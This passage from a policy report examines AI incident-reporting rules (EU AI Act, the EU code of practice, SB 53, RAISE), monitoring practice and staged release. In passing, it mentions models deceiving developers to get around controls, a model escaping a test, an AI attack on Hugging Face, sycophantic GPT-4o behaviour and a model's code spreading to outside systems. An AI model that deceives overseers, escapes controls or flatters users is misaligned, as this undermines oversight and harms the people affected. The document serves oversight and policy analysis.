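The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or deployer learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, and the national authority has seven days from receiving the report to take its own measures.

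Deployers have duties too. They must monitor the system and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, a Polish guide to the rules. The hospital in the example would therefore have to tell the system's maker.

These rules depend on what happened rather than on what the assessment listed, so they cover harms that nobody foresaw. But they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage. A general chatbot that draws users away from their friends isn't on the high-risk list, and loneliness would rarely count as serious harm to health.

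Diffuse harm is also hard to fit into Article 73. It is unclear whether a statistical excess, such as extra cases of sleep disorders that nobody could trace to the system in any one patient, would count as an incident.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes a single system and a single event. They give the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and pushed up prices without explicit coordination. None of the companies would have seen an obvious malfunction to report.

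The European Commission took comments on that draft until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but that version doesn't seem to be public yet. According to Hunton, another law firm, the draft counts wrong classifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. A provider would have to report them only if they led to one of the four outcomes above.

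It is also unclear who the duty applies to today. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when Articles 72 and 73 began to apply to AI in certain regulated products. But Osborne Clarke's redline shows that the July amendments postponed Article 6, which defines "high-risk", to the same dates as the assessment duties, in December 2027 and August 2028. Under Article 111, a system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means the maker of a hiring tool sold today may never have to report an incident if it makes no significant change to the design. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

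The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. Spain's AI supervisor has already published a guide. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, the guide recommends tracking indicators of performance and safety, with automatic alerts when they change. These alerts should catch a system that becomes less accurate, but they would miss a harm that no indicator measures.

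### Duties on developers of the most capable models

Separate EU rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) describes these as models with very advanced computing capabilities that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

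A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines for the first report. Companies that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The code also requires signatories to decide who within the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements matter because noticing a problem isn't enough. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts.

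OpenAI reported the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible gap is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion might cover an attack by an unreleased model, even if the attack caused real harm.

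In July 2025, Wei and Heim could name only China and the EU as jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York had bills at the time, and both have since passed laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
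- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers severe incidents involving frontier models and has a shorter reporting deadline.

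| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Covers a severe harm nobody listed? | Covers a slow or diffuse harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes | Only with a likely causal link to a serious outcome |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Yes | Only with a likely causal link to a serious outcome |
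| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if it is one of the four kinds | Almost never |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Only if it is a severe safety incident | Almost never |

A new kind of disaster would probably trigger at least one of these duties, but emotional dependence in a million users probably wouldn't, unless it led to deaths or serious illness that someone could link to the system.

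### Whether organisations are able to monitor

A duty to report achieves little if a company can't detect the harm. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. They work or worked at NIST, the US standards agency, which published the document as NIST AI 800-4. In 2025 they held three workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

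- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operations: whether the service stays available and consistent;
- human factors: whether people understand the system and get good results from it;
- security: whether attackers can break into or misuse it;
- compliance: whether it follows laws and standards;
- large-scale impacts: whether it helps people to flourish.

Many difficulties applied to several categories. Practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often couldn't see how other companies used a model. Products changed quickly, competition discouraged openness, and qualified staff were hard to find. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", the same problem as in the hospital example. Other difficulties were specific to one category, such as recognising deceptive behaviour or capturing how people and AI systems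 influence each other over time.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao, Keller and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this area. Emotional reliance probably belongs in it. But they collected opinions, so their results can't show how many companies monitor their systems or how much harm goes undetected. They also considered only the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, which leaves out wider social and economic trends, where many slow harms would appear.

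### Designs for a public reporting system

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, medicines and pesticides. They identified seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which kinds of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come to count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

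Industries differ in how they gather reports. US drug regulators run one main system, MedWatch, with different forms for different groups. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary programmes, each for a different group, such as pilots, flight attendants or air traffic controllers. A proposed third approach would let government, companies and non-profits run their own systems under a common standard.

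Collecting reports through several channels can give a fuller picture of harm. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. In the median study of drug reactions, about 6% were reported. However, a pilot is much more likely to notice a bird strike than a user is to notice growing dependence on a chatbot. Pesticides are a closer comparison to AI, because their harm also spreads well beyond the user. US reporting on pesticides draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and many government bodies.

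Critics worry about privacy, since useful reports may contain intimate conversations. Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom. But a government can learn a lot from totals by sector, conversations users choose to donate, or anonymised summaries like those Anthropic produces with Clio. These methods work better for common harms than for rare, severe ones, where an investigator usually needs the details of the individual case.

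Cost is another concern. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that governments can start small and expand over time, without creating a large agency. Stein and colleagues suggest that existing staff could begin by collecting reports of harm from public sources. These proposals address the cost of starting a system better than the cost of running one, since somebody still has to investigate the serious reports. Stein and colleagues also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless companies have a reason to do it well.

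Companies may also hide incidents if a report could lead to a fine. Wei and Heim conclude that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, and suggest separate ones. For example, employees could report confidentially to a body that only shares lessons, while members of the public report to a regulator that can audit the company. According to act legal, the Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should encourage reporting, although a claimant might still use the facts in court if they became public.

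Finally, a system open to everyone could attract a flood of trivial reports. The split between compulsory and voluntary reports that Gailmard and colleagues recommend would reduce the problem. Analysts can also screen minor reports for unusual patterns instead of investigating each one, which works better with more reports.

### What staged release can achieve

Even a good reporting system takes time to work, so the harm also depends on how many people use the AI system in the meantime. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and adds more only if no serious problem appears.

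Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 50,000 each week, and the developer needs two weeks to withdraw the system after detecting the harm. With 1 million users, the system harms 20 people each week, so it harms 40 more before the withdrawal. With 500 million users, it harms 20,000 more.

Detection takes time as well. Suppose people report 6% of cases and analysts need ten reports to recognise a pattern. On average, about 167 people (10 / 0.06) will have suffered the harm by then, however many users there are.

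| | 1 million users | 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a week | 20 | 10,000 |
| Reports a week | 1.2 | 600 |
| Average time until the tenth report | 8.3 weeks | 2.8 hours |
| Cases before detection | 167 | 167 |
| Cases while the developer responds | 40 | 20,000 |
| Total cases | 207 | 20,167 |

The small stage prevents nearly all the harm, but only if it lasts long enough. A developer who expanded after two weeks would have received two or three reports on average, and might well have dismissed them. Once a system has 500 million users, fast rollback prevents much more harm than fast detection. Cutting the response time from two weeks to one day would spare about 18,600 people from harm.

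The developer also has to measure harm during each stage of a release, because users may approve of a system that harms them. The approval of OpenAI's trial users, for example, made the flattering GPT-4o update look better than it was. Early users may differ from later ones. If the first users are software engineers, the first stage will show little about how the system affects lonely teenagers.

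### What staged release cannot catch

Slow harms, such as a loss of programmers' skills over two years, can take longer to appear than any practical stage of a staged release. By the time anyone notices, the developer may have released the system to everyone and replaced it several times. A long-term comparison group would help, but few companies would delay a profitable product for two years to keep one.

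Some harms are too rare to appear in a small group. Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 50 million each week. Among 1 million users over ten weeks, the expected number of cases is 0.2, so the chance of seeing none is e⁻⁰·², or about 82%. Among 500 million users, the expected number would be ten every week.

Other harms occur only when many people use a system at once. Magazines closed their submission portals after receiving too many AI-written submissions, which might never have happened with only a few thousand users. One shop's pricing algorithm may also be harmless until its competitors install similar software.

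Staged release also depends on the developer being able to stop. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it on their own computers. Stein and colleagues point out that such a model's hosts could be small and scattered, making data on its use hard to collect. A cloud platform could remove the model, but private copies would remain. If 1 million people kept using it, the harm in the example would affect another 1,040 of them each year.

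A developer can offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. OpenAI did something similar when it released GPT-2 in stages, but it could not recall a version once it was published, so it needed good enough evidence of safety before each release.

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. Switching off the Anthropic model whose code ran on 15 outside systems would not have removed that code. An AI agent with access to other people's computers therefore needs limits on what it can do even in the first stage of release.

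### Minimum monitoring

The data worth collecting depends on why foreseen harm is a poor guide to total harm.

| Why foreseen harm is a poor guide | Minimum monitoring | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen harm does not rise with foreseen harm | Open reports of any kind of harm, together with the amount of use | Users, deployers and platforms |
| Reducing a listed harm increases another | The same measures of related harms before and after each change | The developer |
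| Many small harms differ on average between two versions | A randomly chosen group that gets the new version later | The developer, with survey or medical data |
| Many harms share a cause | A record of which products depend on which models and services, and a way to alert all of them | Platforms and regulators |
| Safeguards have removed most of the listed harm | A regular search for new kinds of harm, including among people whose requests the system blocked | The developer and outside researchers |
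| A few events could hold most of the harm | Reports of near misses, with strict limits on use until someone has investigated them | Developers, including during tests |

Near misses matter most for rare catastrophes because waiting for actual harm gives almost no warning. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, ten years of monitoring has a 99% chance of recording none. Near misses are usually more common than catastrophes. One occurred in the 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1, two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

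Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, but Article 73 covers only events that led to harm. SB 53 covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If a model escaped from a test without deception or harm, neither law would require the company to report it, so other developers would learn of it only if the company chose to tell them.
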